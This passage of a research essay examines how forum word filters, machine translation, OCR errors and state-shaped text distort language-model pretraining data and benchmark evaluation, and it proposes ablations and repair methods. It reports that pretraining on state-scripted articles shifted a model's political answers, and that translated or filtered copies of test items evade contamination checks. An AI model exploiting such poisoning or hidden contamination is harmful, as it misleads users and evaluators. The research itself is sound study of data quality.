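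Translation may not be the whole reason, because half of the English came from FineWeb-Edu's educational pages, which probably contained few insults. A fairer test would translate Indonesian forum posts into English and back. But a website's translated pages have the same weakness as the translated English, because they too describe a foreign country in foreign terms.

### The case that scale washes the errors out

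Random noise in a corpus does little harm. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added sequences of random tokens to OpenWebText and trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on the mixture. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

Part of the explanation is that these models had more training text than they needed. The corpus has 8 billion tokens, and the batch size and number of steps imply that the clean model trained on it about 25 times. The model with 20% noise still trained on the clean part about 20 times. A model that trains on each page only once would lose more.

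In their own explanation, Ru and colleagues assume that noise and clean text never begin the same way. In terms of the averaging formula, the clues then distinguish the two perfectly, so a model can learn bad predictions for the noise without making its other predictions worse.

This supports a good case that scale limits the harm. Larger models use context better, so they should get closer to that ideal. Word filters alter far less than 20% of text, and the test models for *Dolma* did no worse with placeholders than with deletions. A larger corpus also has more unaltered sentences from which a model can learn the right word, and Velasco and Roque's results suggest that a moderate amount of native text can undo much of the harm from a poor translation. A typical filter on a typical forum probably makes no noticeable difference to a model's average performance.

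The altered words don't necessarily disappear. "The vet gave our dog a" could begin a sentence on a filtered forum or on any other site, so the assumption behind the proof fails for real-word substitution. Ru and colleagues also found that noise drawn from a narrow range of tokens, which is easier to predict, raised the loss less than ordinary random noise did. But it lowered the model's average accuracy on four classification tasks from 71.2% to 69.8% with a simple classifier on top, whereas accuracy with 20% ordinary noise was 71.3%. The difference vanished with a more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence that a small effect on loss can accompany a larger one elsewhere.

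### Why systematic errors don't average away

Typing errors average out because people make different ones. One person types "caat" and another "cta", so no single wrong spelling becomes nearly as common as "cat". But if a filter altered two of the first 100 uses of a word, it will have made the same change to about 20,000 of the first million, and the extra text only makes the model's estimate of that 2% rate more exact.

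*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this difference with small models trained on equal amounts of correct and false answers. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of its probability on the correct answer and 41% on all the possible wrong ones together. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes showed no preference for the truth, putting between 43.5% and 48.8% on the correct answer. The false answers were slightly shorter, which explains most of the shortfall from 50%.

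The same experiment with several false rules shows why random errors lose. These results are for the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters.

| False rules in the training text | Correct answer preferred to a single wrong one | Probability on the correct answer against all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |

With two or three rules, the wrong answers together still had about half of the probability. Because this was divided among them, the correct answer was much more probable than any single wrong answer.

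The experiment shows that a model is not more likely to learn a word just because it is the original, so the outcome depends on each word's share and on the clues. But half of the answers in these corpora were false, and few word filters replace close to half of a word's uses. The experiment doesn't suggest that a model would learn a replacement with a 2% share over an original with 98%.

Greater size can even strengthen a systematic pattern. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models political questions about China in Chinese and in English, then had another model judge which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. The judge picked the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Messing, a co-author of the study, later found that newer models completed distinctive phrases from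 state media at substantially higher rates than the older ones had.

This can fit the averaging formula. If larger models are better at recognising a source, they should reproduce its patterns more faithfully when the context points to that source and less often when it doesn't. Increasing scale would then reduce leaking without reducing what the model has learned.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

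The best-known text error to turn up in commercial models is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across a column break and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later the phrase appeared in two papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a separate mistake in translation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

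By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Like a real-word substitution, the phrase looks plausible enough to get past an editor. The publisher Elsevier at first defended it. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes a scornful reply from Magazinov, one of the researchers who named "tortured phrases": "So, we are learning that bacterial cellulose is a kind of 'vegetative structure'." Elsevier later issued a correction.

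To test whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues asked them to complete snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times more likely than the next alternative.

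This is good evidence that a handful of faulty pages can have a lasting effect on a model. It isn't evidence that models often produce the phrase in ordinary use, because a snippet of the original paper is about the strongest cue a prompt could contain. Someone who asked the same models how to photograph a cell might never see the phrase. Asking that question without the snippets would have been an easy and useful control.

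How the phrase entered the models is also uncertain. Snoswell and colleagues call Common Crawl the "most likely vector", because it was in GPT-3's training data but not in that of the older models, GPT-2 and BERT. But GPT-3 is also far larger, so it might have memorised a rare phrase that the older models were trained on but did not memorise.

### Text that governments have shaped

Censorship also changes text at the source, though mostly by removing it or discouraging people from writing it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt looked for the effect in seven models from four American companies. They also searched Common Crawl for 326 domains known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found text from 325. Censored text is therefore available to anyone who trains on Common Crawl, but this search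 doesn't show how much of it there is.

They then asked each model to "tell me about" a range of subjects, writing each request in both the Simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China and the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording was otherwise identical, so differences in translation couldn't explain the results. The subjects were 1,147 sensitive terms, such as banned keywords and the names of dissidents, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They asked each model each question ten times.

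| Measure, with questions in Chinese | Models with a significant difference, sensitive subjects | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model refused to answer | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| How opinionated the answers were | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| How closely the answers resembled censored text | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| How strongly subjects went with opinionated adjectives | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The refusals are the hardest result to interpret, although they look like the clearest. The models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times, against 7,850 in Simplified), whereas one would expect the reverse if censored text had made the Simplified answers more cautious. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in either direction. The difference may reflect the companies' safety training more than the corpus.

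The second and third rows are better evidence, because the differences had to be in the expected direction. But ordinary nouns produced some of the same differences, so part of the effect must come from something other than censorship, such as cultural differences between the places that use the two scripts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the cause without knowing the training data. Their study is fairly good evidence that a model answers differently depending on which group of sources a question resembles, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

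To test the cause directly, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample from CulturaX. They then compared each new model's answers with the original's.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the other two sets also shifted the answers in that direction, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on the random sample both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

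The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, but there was also some effect in English. It was larger in Japanese than in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with Chinese. The experiment probably exaggerates what the same articles would do in ordinary pretraining, because they came at the end of training and in high concentration. It is still the clearest demonstration that text from one consistent source can change a model's answers, mostly but not only in contexts that resemble the source.

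### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study seems to have pretrained otherwise identical models with and without the changes that forum word filters make. The closest is *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), which compares two models with 128 million parameters, one trained on a full corpus and the other on what remained after a word blocklist removed documents. The model trained on the full corpus did better on both language tests. This ablation (an experiment that adds or removes one ingredient) removed whole documents rather than replacing words.

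An ablation for word filters would be simple to build, because the experimenters could apply the filters themselves and so would know the original words. They could take 20 billion tokens of web text, choose forum-like hosts that supply 2% of the uses of certain words, and prepare five versions of the text. The last three columns of the table give the averaging formula's predicted probability of the altered form, assuming the clues from the earlier example.

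| Version of the corpus | What changes | Neutral context | Forum-like context | Context unlike a forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nothing | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Host rule | Each listed word becomes one fixed real word on the chosen hosts | 2% | 50% | 0.04% |
| Scattered | The same replacements, equally many, spread at random over all hosts | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Random word | A different real word each time, on the chosen hosts | 2%, shared among many words | 50%, shared | 0.04%, shared |
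| Mask | Asterisks on the chosen hosts | 2% | 50% | 0.04% |

Comparing the host rule with the scattered version would show how well a model confines the damage. Comparing the host rule with the random-word version would show how much worse a systematic error is than a random one of the same size.

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) is a good example to follow for the training. To study noise, it replaces some training sequences with random tokens and keeps the batch size, sequence length and other settings the same. It uses a 160-million-parameter model for most tests and a one-billion-parameter model to check whether the effect persists, and it averages results over three random starting points. Training both sizes from three starting points on each of the five versions would take 30 runs. At roughly six operations per parameter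 per token, those runs would need about 1,450 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, which a university could afford.

The experimenters shouldn't rely on average loss. If the listed words make up 1% of all tokens and the model gives 2% of the probability to an altered form, the loss rises by about 0.02 at each of those words, or 0.0002 on average. With a total loss of around 3, that is a 0.007% change, probably smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. The experimenters should instead measure the probability of each altered word in a few thousand test sentences for each kind of context.

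They would need a control for each word and each model. With 200 word pairs, each run could apply the rules to half the pairs and leave the rest alone, and some runs could swap the halves. The unaltered model is a necessary control because small models also assign probability to text that was not in their training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, the smallest model assigned about a third of its probability to answers that never occurred in training, even with no false rule in the corpus, while the largest assigned them 0.3%.

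To make the results more useful, the experimenters could plant invented facts that appear only on the filtered hosts, then ask the models about them using the original word. They could also give every model the usual chatbot training and test it again, since most people never use a model straight from pretraining.

The neutral context would be the most informative. If the small and large models both give the altered form a probability of about 2% there, scale isn't removing the error. If the large model gives it much less than 2%, it is either using clues that the experimenters missed or discounting rewritten text in a way that doesn't lower the loss.

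## How rewritten text can distort evaluation

Site-level rewriting can also mislead the people who test a model. It can hide copies of test questions in the training data, and it can cause a program that counts swear words to miss abusive text. A machine-translated test may also share patterns of wording with machine-translated pages in the corpus, so a model could score higher by reproducing them. Experiments have shown that standard checks can miss translated test questions. The evidence for the other effects is less direct, and some are supported only by reasoning.

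### Searching the training data for test questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. If the training data includes those questions, which researchers call contamination, a model may score well by reproducing memorized answers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* describes a search for contamination in C4 that looked for exact matches to the whole text of each test item, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

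| Test text | Share found in C4 |
|---|---|
| QNLI, sentences from Wikipedia | 53.6% |
| QNLI, questions | 1.8% |
| TIFU, short summaries | 24.9% |
| TIFU, long summaries | 1.9% |
| XSum, one-sentence summaries | 15.5% |

The highest and lowest rates both come from QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. The sentences were easy to find because many sites copy Wikipedia, but a model that has read them hasn't necessarily seen the questions or the answers. A match in the summary tests is more serious because the matching text is the answer.

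The search found far fewer long summaries than short ones. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places where a copy can differ from the original, and a single difference prevents an exact match. Short sentences can also match by coincidence.

Other checks look for shared runs of words, usually 8 to 13 words long. Take this invented test item of 25 words:

> The museum's new guide explains how a wealthy merchant paid for the medieval bridge that still carries walkers across the river to the old market.

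If the training data has a copy of the test sentence that passed through Yahoo Mail, the copy will have "medireview" in place of "medieval". That word is the 13th of 25, so every run of 13 words includes it, and the copy has no 13-word run in common with the test item. Of the 18 runs of eight words, ten don't include it and still match.

| Check | Exact copy | "Medireview" copy | Japanese translation |
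|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | finds it | misses it | misses it |
| Any run of 13 words | finds it | misses it | misses it |
| Any run of 8 words | finds it | finds it | misses it |
| Similar meaning | finds it | should find it | may find it, if the program handles Japanese |

Replacing one word can't hide an item of 26 words or more from the 13-word check, because at least 13 words in a row remain on one side of the replacement, but replacing several words can. Checking for shorter runs catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches, especially in multiple-choice tests. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives an example where two different questions matched because they had the same pattern of answer options.

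Recent checks often find little contamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a search for 13-word matches between 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks and samples of four corpora. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. But each sample had at most a million documents, whereas C4 has 365 million. The search would also have missed the "medireview" sentence.

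### Copies in another language or in other words

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether training a model on translated test questions can raise its score on the originals. They trained four open models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, then gave them the English questions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Llama's from 33.2% to 43.1%. Qwen3 gained about three points and Gemma about six. A common check, which looks for text that a model predicts unusually well, did no better than guessing at identifying the English questions.

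Some of the gains may come from practice with this kind of test rather than from remembering answers, because the comparison models were not trained on any extra Arabic questions. A second comparison group trained on Arabic translations of different questions would have separated the two effects. The experiment also used fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, which probably has a stronger effect than including the same pages in pretraining would.

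Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, found that training models on translated test questions raised their scores and that the usual checks didn't detect the contamination. To detect it, they replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This should make the test easier for a model that understands the question, since the wrong options are now off the subject. It doesn't help a model that only remembers which answers were correct, because every option is now the correct answer to some question.

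Corpus builders who translate text themselves can avoid part of the problem by checking the source text for test material first. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) did this for a training corpus in 36 languages, comparing source documents with runs of 8 to 13 words from each test. But someone who finds a website's Japanese translation in a crawl may not have the English original to check.

Matching by meaning can find copies that share few words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied it to the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched for the texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether each text set the same task as the question. A 13-word overlap check would have removed only 6.1% of the confirmed pairs for one programming test and 0.1% for another.

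Those percentages don't apply to word filters, because a filtered copy shares nearly all its words with the original, while a typical pair in the study was two programs for the same task, such as flattening a nested list. Matching by meaning should therefore find filtered copies easily, but it takes a lot of computing. Processing 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight H100 chips, and that text included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking 100 candidates could produce five or six false matches per question, so the researchers had a second model check the accepted pairs.

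If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can test only the model. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' performance on original test items and on nine paraphrases of each. A model that does unusually well on the original wording has probably seen it before. This pattern appeared in 67.9% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, a test of recognising paraphrases.

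For FLORES, a translation test, the figure was only 1.2%, which is no more than chance would produce at the researchers' 5% significance threshold. Earlier studies with other methods had flagged all seven models they checked. The methods measure different things, since a model can have seen a text without doing better on its exact wording. This method would probably also miss some altered copies, because the original wording should have less of an advantage over a paraphrase if the model learned the test item from a filtered copy.

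### Tests that are themselves translations

Uppadhyay and colleagues also surveyed 242 test datasets. They counted each language of each dataset separately and found that 56% were translations from English. If a model's training data in a language is also mostly machine-translated, the model may score higher on these tests by writing like a translation. In Yiddish, for example, the reference answer may have a Germanic word where a native writer would use the Hebrew-derived "mishpokhe" (family). A model trained on translated pages may then match that answer more closely than one trained on native writing.

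Kunz's results are some evidence that models trained on translated text have an advantage on similar translations. But she measured how well the models predicted text, and a small advantage in prediction might not change their answers to test questions.

Katz and colleagues compared their Yiddish model, which they trained mainly on native text, with Qwen3, a general model of the same size. Their model did far better at translating English into Yiddish when the reference translations came from native writers, scoring 75.3 against 45.3. On three machine-translated tests, Qwen3 came out ahead:

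| Machine-translated test | Yiddish model | Its base model, Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS-Wiki) | 62.9 | 55.8 | 75.2 |
| Everyday reasoning (PIQA) | 47.1 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| Writing questions (WikiQA) | 34.4 | 32.3 | 34.8 |

Other explanations fit these results at least as well as a reward for imitating translations. Qwen3 did no better than chance on PIQA, which has two options per question, and the WikiQA gap is tiny. The PAWS-Wiki gap is large, but Qwen3 may have seen the questions. PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the same test, showed the strongest signs of contamination in Uppadhyay and colleagues' study. The Yiddish model beat its own base model on all three tests, so training on native text didn't lower its scores.

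*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the translator affects scores. The study gave 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The table shows average accuracy across the languages it compared.

| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
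|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The models did better on the machine-translated versions in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. Du and colleagues think language models' translations are easier because they stay closer to the English. Mistakes in the human translations, or a similarity between the machine translations and the models' training text, could have the same effect. The study can't separate these causes, but it shows that an evaluator who uses machine translation may underestimate how much worse a model performs in other languages than in English.

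Translation errors can also lower scores. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined tests that DeepL had translated into European languages. In a French question about morals, the answer "Wrong" became "Faux", which means "false". In a Danish science question, a shorter distance became a shorter time, and in a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet became metres but the numbers stayed the same.

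Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when a translation had at least one error, after the researchers controlled for whether the model could answer the English question. According to the most reliable automatic marker, errors affected 63% of the translated answers, which implies an average loss of about four points. Correcting for the errors hardly changed the ranking of the eight models. The link between translation errors and wrong answers is only a correlation, and even the most reliable marker agreed only partly with professional translators about where the errors were.

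Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested the effect of unnatural wording by having a language model rewrite 119 translated MMLU questions in more natural Chinese while keeping their content. Models' scores rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1, so the average effect could well be zero. Scores should have fallen if the models had been benefiting from English-like phrasing.

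Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions where the translation seemed to have caused trouble. But Lin and colleagues had chosen those questions because at least one of the tested models got the Chinese version wrong and the English version right, so some improvement was likely with any new wording. The study is small, but it does not support the idea that translated tests inflate every model's score.

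### Abuse that a counter can't see

A simple way to measure toxic language is to count words from a list. The result depends on what a site's filter did to those words:

| Text on the page | Word list | What the writer meant |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | counts it | An insult |
| You are an \*\*\*\*\* | misses it | An insult |
| You are an sweetheart (after a filter's replacement) | misses it | An insult |
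| I love ■■■■■■■ in spring | misses it | Praise for Belgium |

Suppose two forums each have one insult per 100 posts, but the second masks four fifths of its insults. The list would match 1 insult per 100 posts in the first forum and 0.2 in the second, so the second would look five times cleaner. Counting every mask as an insult would correct much of this but would also count "Belgium". Comparisons between whole corpora, such as the counts of toxic language by Elazar and colleagues, could be distorted in the same way if one corpus has more masked text. A blocklist like C4's makes this more likely, because it removes pages that contain listed words but can keep pages where those words are masked.

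These errors follow from how a word list works, but it is less clear how badly masks affect classifiers, which judge the whole sentence. Nozza and Hovy cite four studies from 2016 to 2019 which showed that language software often ignored disguised words or treated them as unknown, and that this affected hate speech detection. They don't say how large the effect was, and the studies are too old to show how current models behave. A current model can probably read `cr*p` as "crap", but a fixed string such as Wykop's gives no clue to the original word.

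A classifier may also learn to treat the mask as a sign of abuse. That would help it find masked insults, but it would also flag friendly swearing. It is harder to allow for filters that replace an insult with a real word such as "sweetheart", because that word normally makes a sentence look kind.

Measurements of a model's output have the same weakness. A model that learned from masked forum posts to write insults with asterisks would score as more polite on a word-list test than a model that writes the same insults in full.

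Du and colleagues tested models on translated text, asking them to judge whether it was toxic. Accuracy was 37 points lower on human translations into Swahili than on the English originals, and 20 points lower for Thai. Across all the safety tests, accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil. The researchers attribute the difference to the toxicity items, which people had translated into Swahili and a language model had translated into Tamil. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the languages also differ.

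### Checks an evaluator can run

The most direct check is to test each item in its original and altered wording. Items with the same result in both versions provide no evidence about the effect of the change, so the evaluator compares only those with different results. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 mini answered 169 MMLU questions in the original English and in a version translated into Chinese and back. It got 12 questions right only in the original and four right only in the translated version. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 7.7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

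The two versions must otherwise be identical. Lin and colleagues' program at first labelled each option twice in the rewritten questions, as in "A. A.", and different families of models seemed to react differently. That pattern disappeared when they fixed the labels. In one of Uppadhyay and colleagues' tests, changing only the dataset's name in the prompt changed a model's apparent recognition of the same 100 questions by 1 to 23 points.

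Paired items can test each of the three problems:

- For a contamination check, the evaluator takes 200 test items that the check finds in the corpus, applies a filter's rule to the corpus copies, and counts how many the check still finds.
- For a toxicity measure, the evaluator masks words in 200 abusive and 200 harmless sentences, using several styles, and counts how many verdicts change in each group.
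- For a translated test, the evaluator takes questions by native writers and makes a second version by translating them into English and back.

The last check needs two models, one trained on native text and one on translated text. Suppose the native-trained model scores 64% on the original questions and 65% on the round-trip version, while the other scores 60% and 66%. The second model gains five points more from the translated wording, which would be good evidence that imitating translated text raises scores on the test.

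An easier control is to use an existing test written by native speakers. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 29 models on translated MMLU questions and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For Swedish entrance and licensing exams, the two rankings put about 95% of model pairs in the same order. For questions about Swedish people and events, the figure was about 75%. That test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so its format may explain part of the gap.

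A translated test may therefore be good enough to rank models on school subjects, but evaluators need native questions to test local knowledge. Raw scores are harder to compare because the questions differ. In Lin and colleagues' study, Qwen-Max scored 72.7% on translated MMLU and 85.1% on Chinese exam questions, while GPT-4o scored about 78% on both. Qwen-Max might have trouble with translated wording, or it might know more about Chinese exams.

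Finally, an evaluator can count altered forms in what a model writes. Katz and colleagues had models translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish and counted the words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin. These made up 6.2% of the content words in the native writers' versions, 4.7% in the researchers' own model's and 1.6% in Llama's. A standard automatic score for translation quality correlated only weakly (0.23) with how many of these words a translation preserved, so an evaluator who relied on it would miss most of the difference.

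For a word filter, the evaluator could have the model write several hundred short texts that need the original word, then count how many contain the replacement. Counting texts is better than counting individual words because such errors tend to cluster. If none of 300 texts has the error, the true rate for that kind of prompt is probably below 1%. Some of the prompts should be in the style of the filtered forum.

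## Choosing whether to drop, repair, label or keep the text

Once an audit has produced a tested rule, the corpus builder must decide what to do with the documents that match it. The best choice depends on the kind of rewriting and on how much other text exists in the same language and on the same subject.

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the documents | Cheap; needs only a list of hosts or pages | Loses sound text, sometimes much of a dialect or subject |
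| Repair the words | Keeps the document and removes the error | Adds new errors if a program has to guess |
| Label the source | Helps a model connect a site's habits with that site | Most prompts name no site |
| Keep the text | Preserves how people write online | The model learns the altered words too |

### Dropping a host

Dropping a host needs only metadata, so the builder doesn't have to rescan the text. But dropping a forum that replaces "cat" with "dog" also removes its many pages that never mentioned cats.

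In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored 3.01 million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten classifiers that builders use to select training text. Depending on the classifier, 43–62% of the variation in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages of the same host. A builder who drops a whole host will therefore usually lose some good pages.

Quality scores can mislead builders about which non-English hosts are worth keeping. DCLM's classifier, which was trained on English text, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. Another classifier trained on English text scored English hosts higher.

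Dropping text can also remove much more of one group's writing than of others'. C4's word-list filter, for example, disproportionately removed text in African American English. Before dropping a host, the builder should check how much of the dataset's text in each dialect and language, and on each subject, comes from that host.

### Restoring the original words

Repair is safe when the raw HTML or another capture contains the original text. Cloudflare's placeholders are the easiest to repair because a program can decode them before extraction. The builder's usual privacy rule can then remove the real email addresses and leave repaired program code, such as `C@`, in place.

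The builder should extract the repaired pages with the same program as the rest of the corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extraction programs on the same crawled pages, then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one program. Combining the results gave up to 71% more tokens than the best single program without lowering average test scores.

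The choice of program also affects what remains on a page. One of the three, jusText, usually removes tables. When Li and colleagues added pages with tables to the training text, models scored 11.9% on questions about tables if the best program had processed the pages and 1.6% if jusText had. A builder who changed programs during a repair could therefore mistake the new program's effect for the repair's.

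Re-extraction is feasible for a whole corpus. *AICC* (2025) describes a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl's HTML with a small language model. The model labels the parts of each page instead of writing new text, so it should be less likely to introduce wrong words than a model that rewrites pages.

If the original comes from an earlier capture, restoring only the altered word is safer than swapping in the whole older page, which may lack later replies and corrections. Replacing a translated page with its original changes the language of the text, so a French corpus would lose a discussion that had been translated into French.

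Repairing text without the original involves guessing. The BAN-PL unmasking procedure, for example, chooses at random when several words fit. A wrong guess can also be harder to notice than the asterisks it replaces, because readers have no reason to doubt an ordinary word.

### Leaving the damaged word out of training

Loss masking lets a builder keep a document without training the model to write its altered words. The training program ignores the loss for the tokens in those words, so the model still receives them as input but doesn't learn to predict them.

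Suppose a filter has changed "cat" to "dog" in "The vet gave our dog a rabies jab". If the builder masks the loss on "dog", the model still learns to predict "a rabies jab" with "dog" in its context. In a stricter version, the builder also replaces "dog" with a special marker, so the model never sees the wrong word but has less context for the rest.

For a fixed replacement, the builder can mask every "dog" on that forum, including those that people typed, without working out which ones the filter changed. The model then learns how often to write "cat" and "dog" from other hosts, where both words are intact. In 100,000 documents of 500 tokens each, masking one token per document removes only 0.2% of the training signal, while dropping the documents removes all of it.

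The best evidence for acting on individual tokens rather than whole documents comes from a study of a different problem, which tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, filtering out either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens.

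Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents. For the same loss of medical ability, it did less harm to the models' predictions of biology text. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with medical tokens replaced by a marker, and about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering.

The advantage over document filtering should partly apply to rewritten text, because a forum filter also alters only a few words in otherwise useful documents. The figure of 7,000 doesn't apply, because it measures how thoroughly the researchers removed a whole subject, while a corpus builder wants to correct one word and keep the subject.

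Finding words that a website has substituted is also a different task from finding medical words. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to recognise medical words from their context, and it still disagreed with about 11% of the reference labels. Filtering the training data became much less effective when they added random labelling errors. A classifier would have little chance of recognising a "dog" inserted by a website's filter. The builder needs the exact rule and host from an audit, and can then find every use with a simple search.

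Nobody seems to have tested loss masking on text altered by forum filters. One possible weakness is that the altered word stays in the model's context. If later sentences describe the "dog" purring, the model may learn to weakly associate dogs with purring.

### Attaching the site's address

Extraction usually removes the site's name. A builder can put it back by placing the site's address before each document, a method called metadata conditioning.

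In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with a web address such as "en.wikipedia.org" before each document. They gave the models the address as input but didn't train them to predict it. For the last 10% of training, they left the addresses out so that the models would also work without them.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. When the researchers skipped the final stage, which leaves out the addresses, and tested the model without addresses, its average fell to 50.3%.

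Random codes worked just as well as the addresses, so the benefit comes mostly from showing the model which documents belong together, not from the meaning of a site's name. A builder could use such codes to avoid naming small forums.

The label has to be specific. In Fan, Hashemi and colleagues' *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for 576 broad combinations of topic and format brought no noticeable gain. A label such as "forum" is probably too broad to distinguish one site's replacements from another's.

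These experiments measured general ability, not whether labelling a site's text stops a model from reproducing that site's patterns elsewhere. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer to testing this in *MAPLE*. They trained models on English-language news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and checked whether the models' preferences moved towards the right answer for each of two countries.

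| Parameters | No labels in pretraining | Labels in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The figures are the share of question pairs on which the models switched correctly. All the models in the table had the country in the prompt, so the small but real difference between the columns comes from the labels in pretraining. The larger model did much better even without the labels.

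Most people's prompts contain no web address, and labels could even make those prompts harder for a model, especially short questions to a chatbot. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the method on artificial languages and found that it weakened models' ability to infer the kind of text from a short context.

The final training stage omits web addresses, so if it includes the filtered forums, the model trains on their altered words with no label and may learn them as general usage. Builders should therefore leave known filtered hosts out of that stage. This precaution is inferred from how the method works, and it would be easy to test.

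*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with such labels. Its builders put the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. After the first 3.8 trillion tokens, they kept the labels but stopped training the model to predict them.

### Rewriting the page with a language model

Some builders use a language model to clean web pages by rewriting them, which can hide changes the website had already made automatically. If a forum filter has produced "an statement of interest", the model will probably correct "an" to "a" and leave "statement", removing the clue an auditor needs to tell that the filter changed a word.

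Builders can train a rewriter to preserve meaning. *RePro* (2025) rewards its rewriter for keeping the meaning, structure and approximate length of the original page. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a rewriter trained to be faithful kept the content in 96.1% of cases when reformatting documents, compared with 34.8% for the untrained model.

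Even a perfectly faithful rewrite would keep a word filter's errors, because the rewriter compares its version with the page the website sent. If the filter changed the author's "cat" to "dog", the rewrite would also have "dog".

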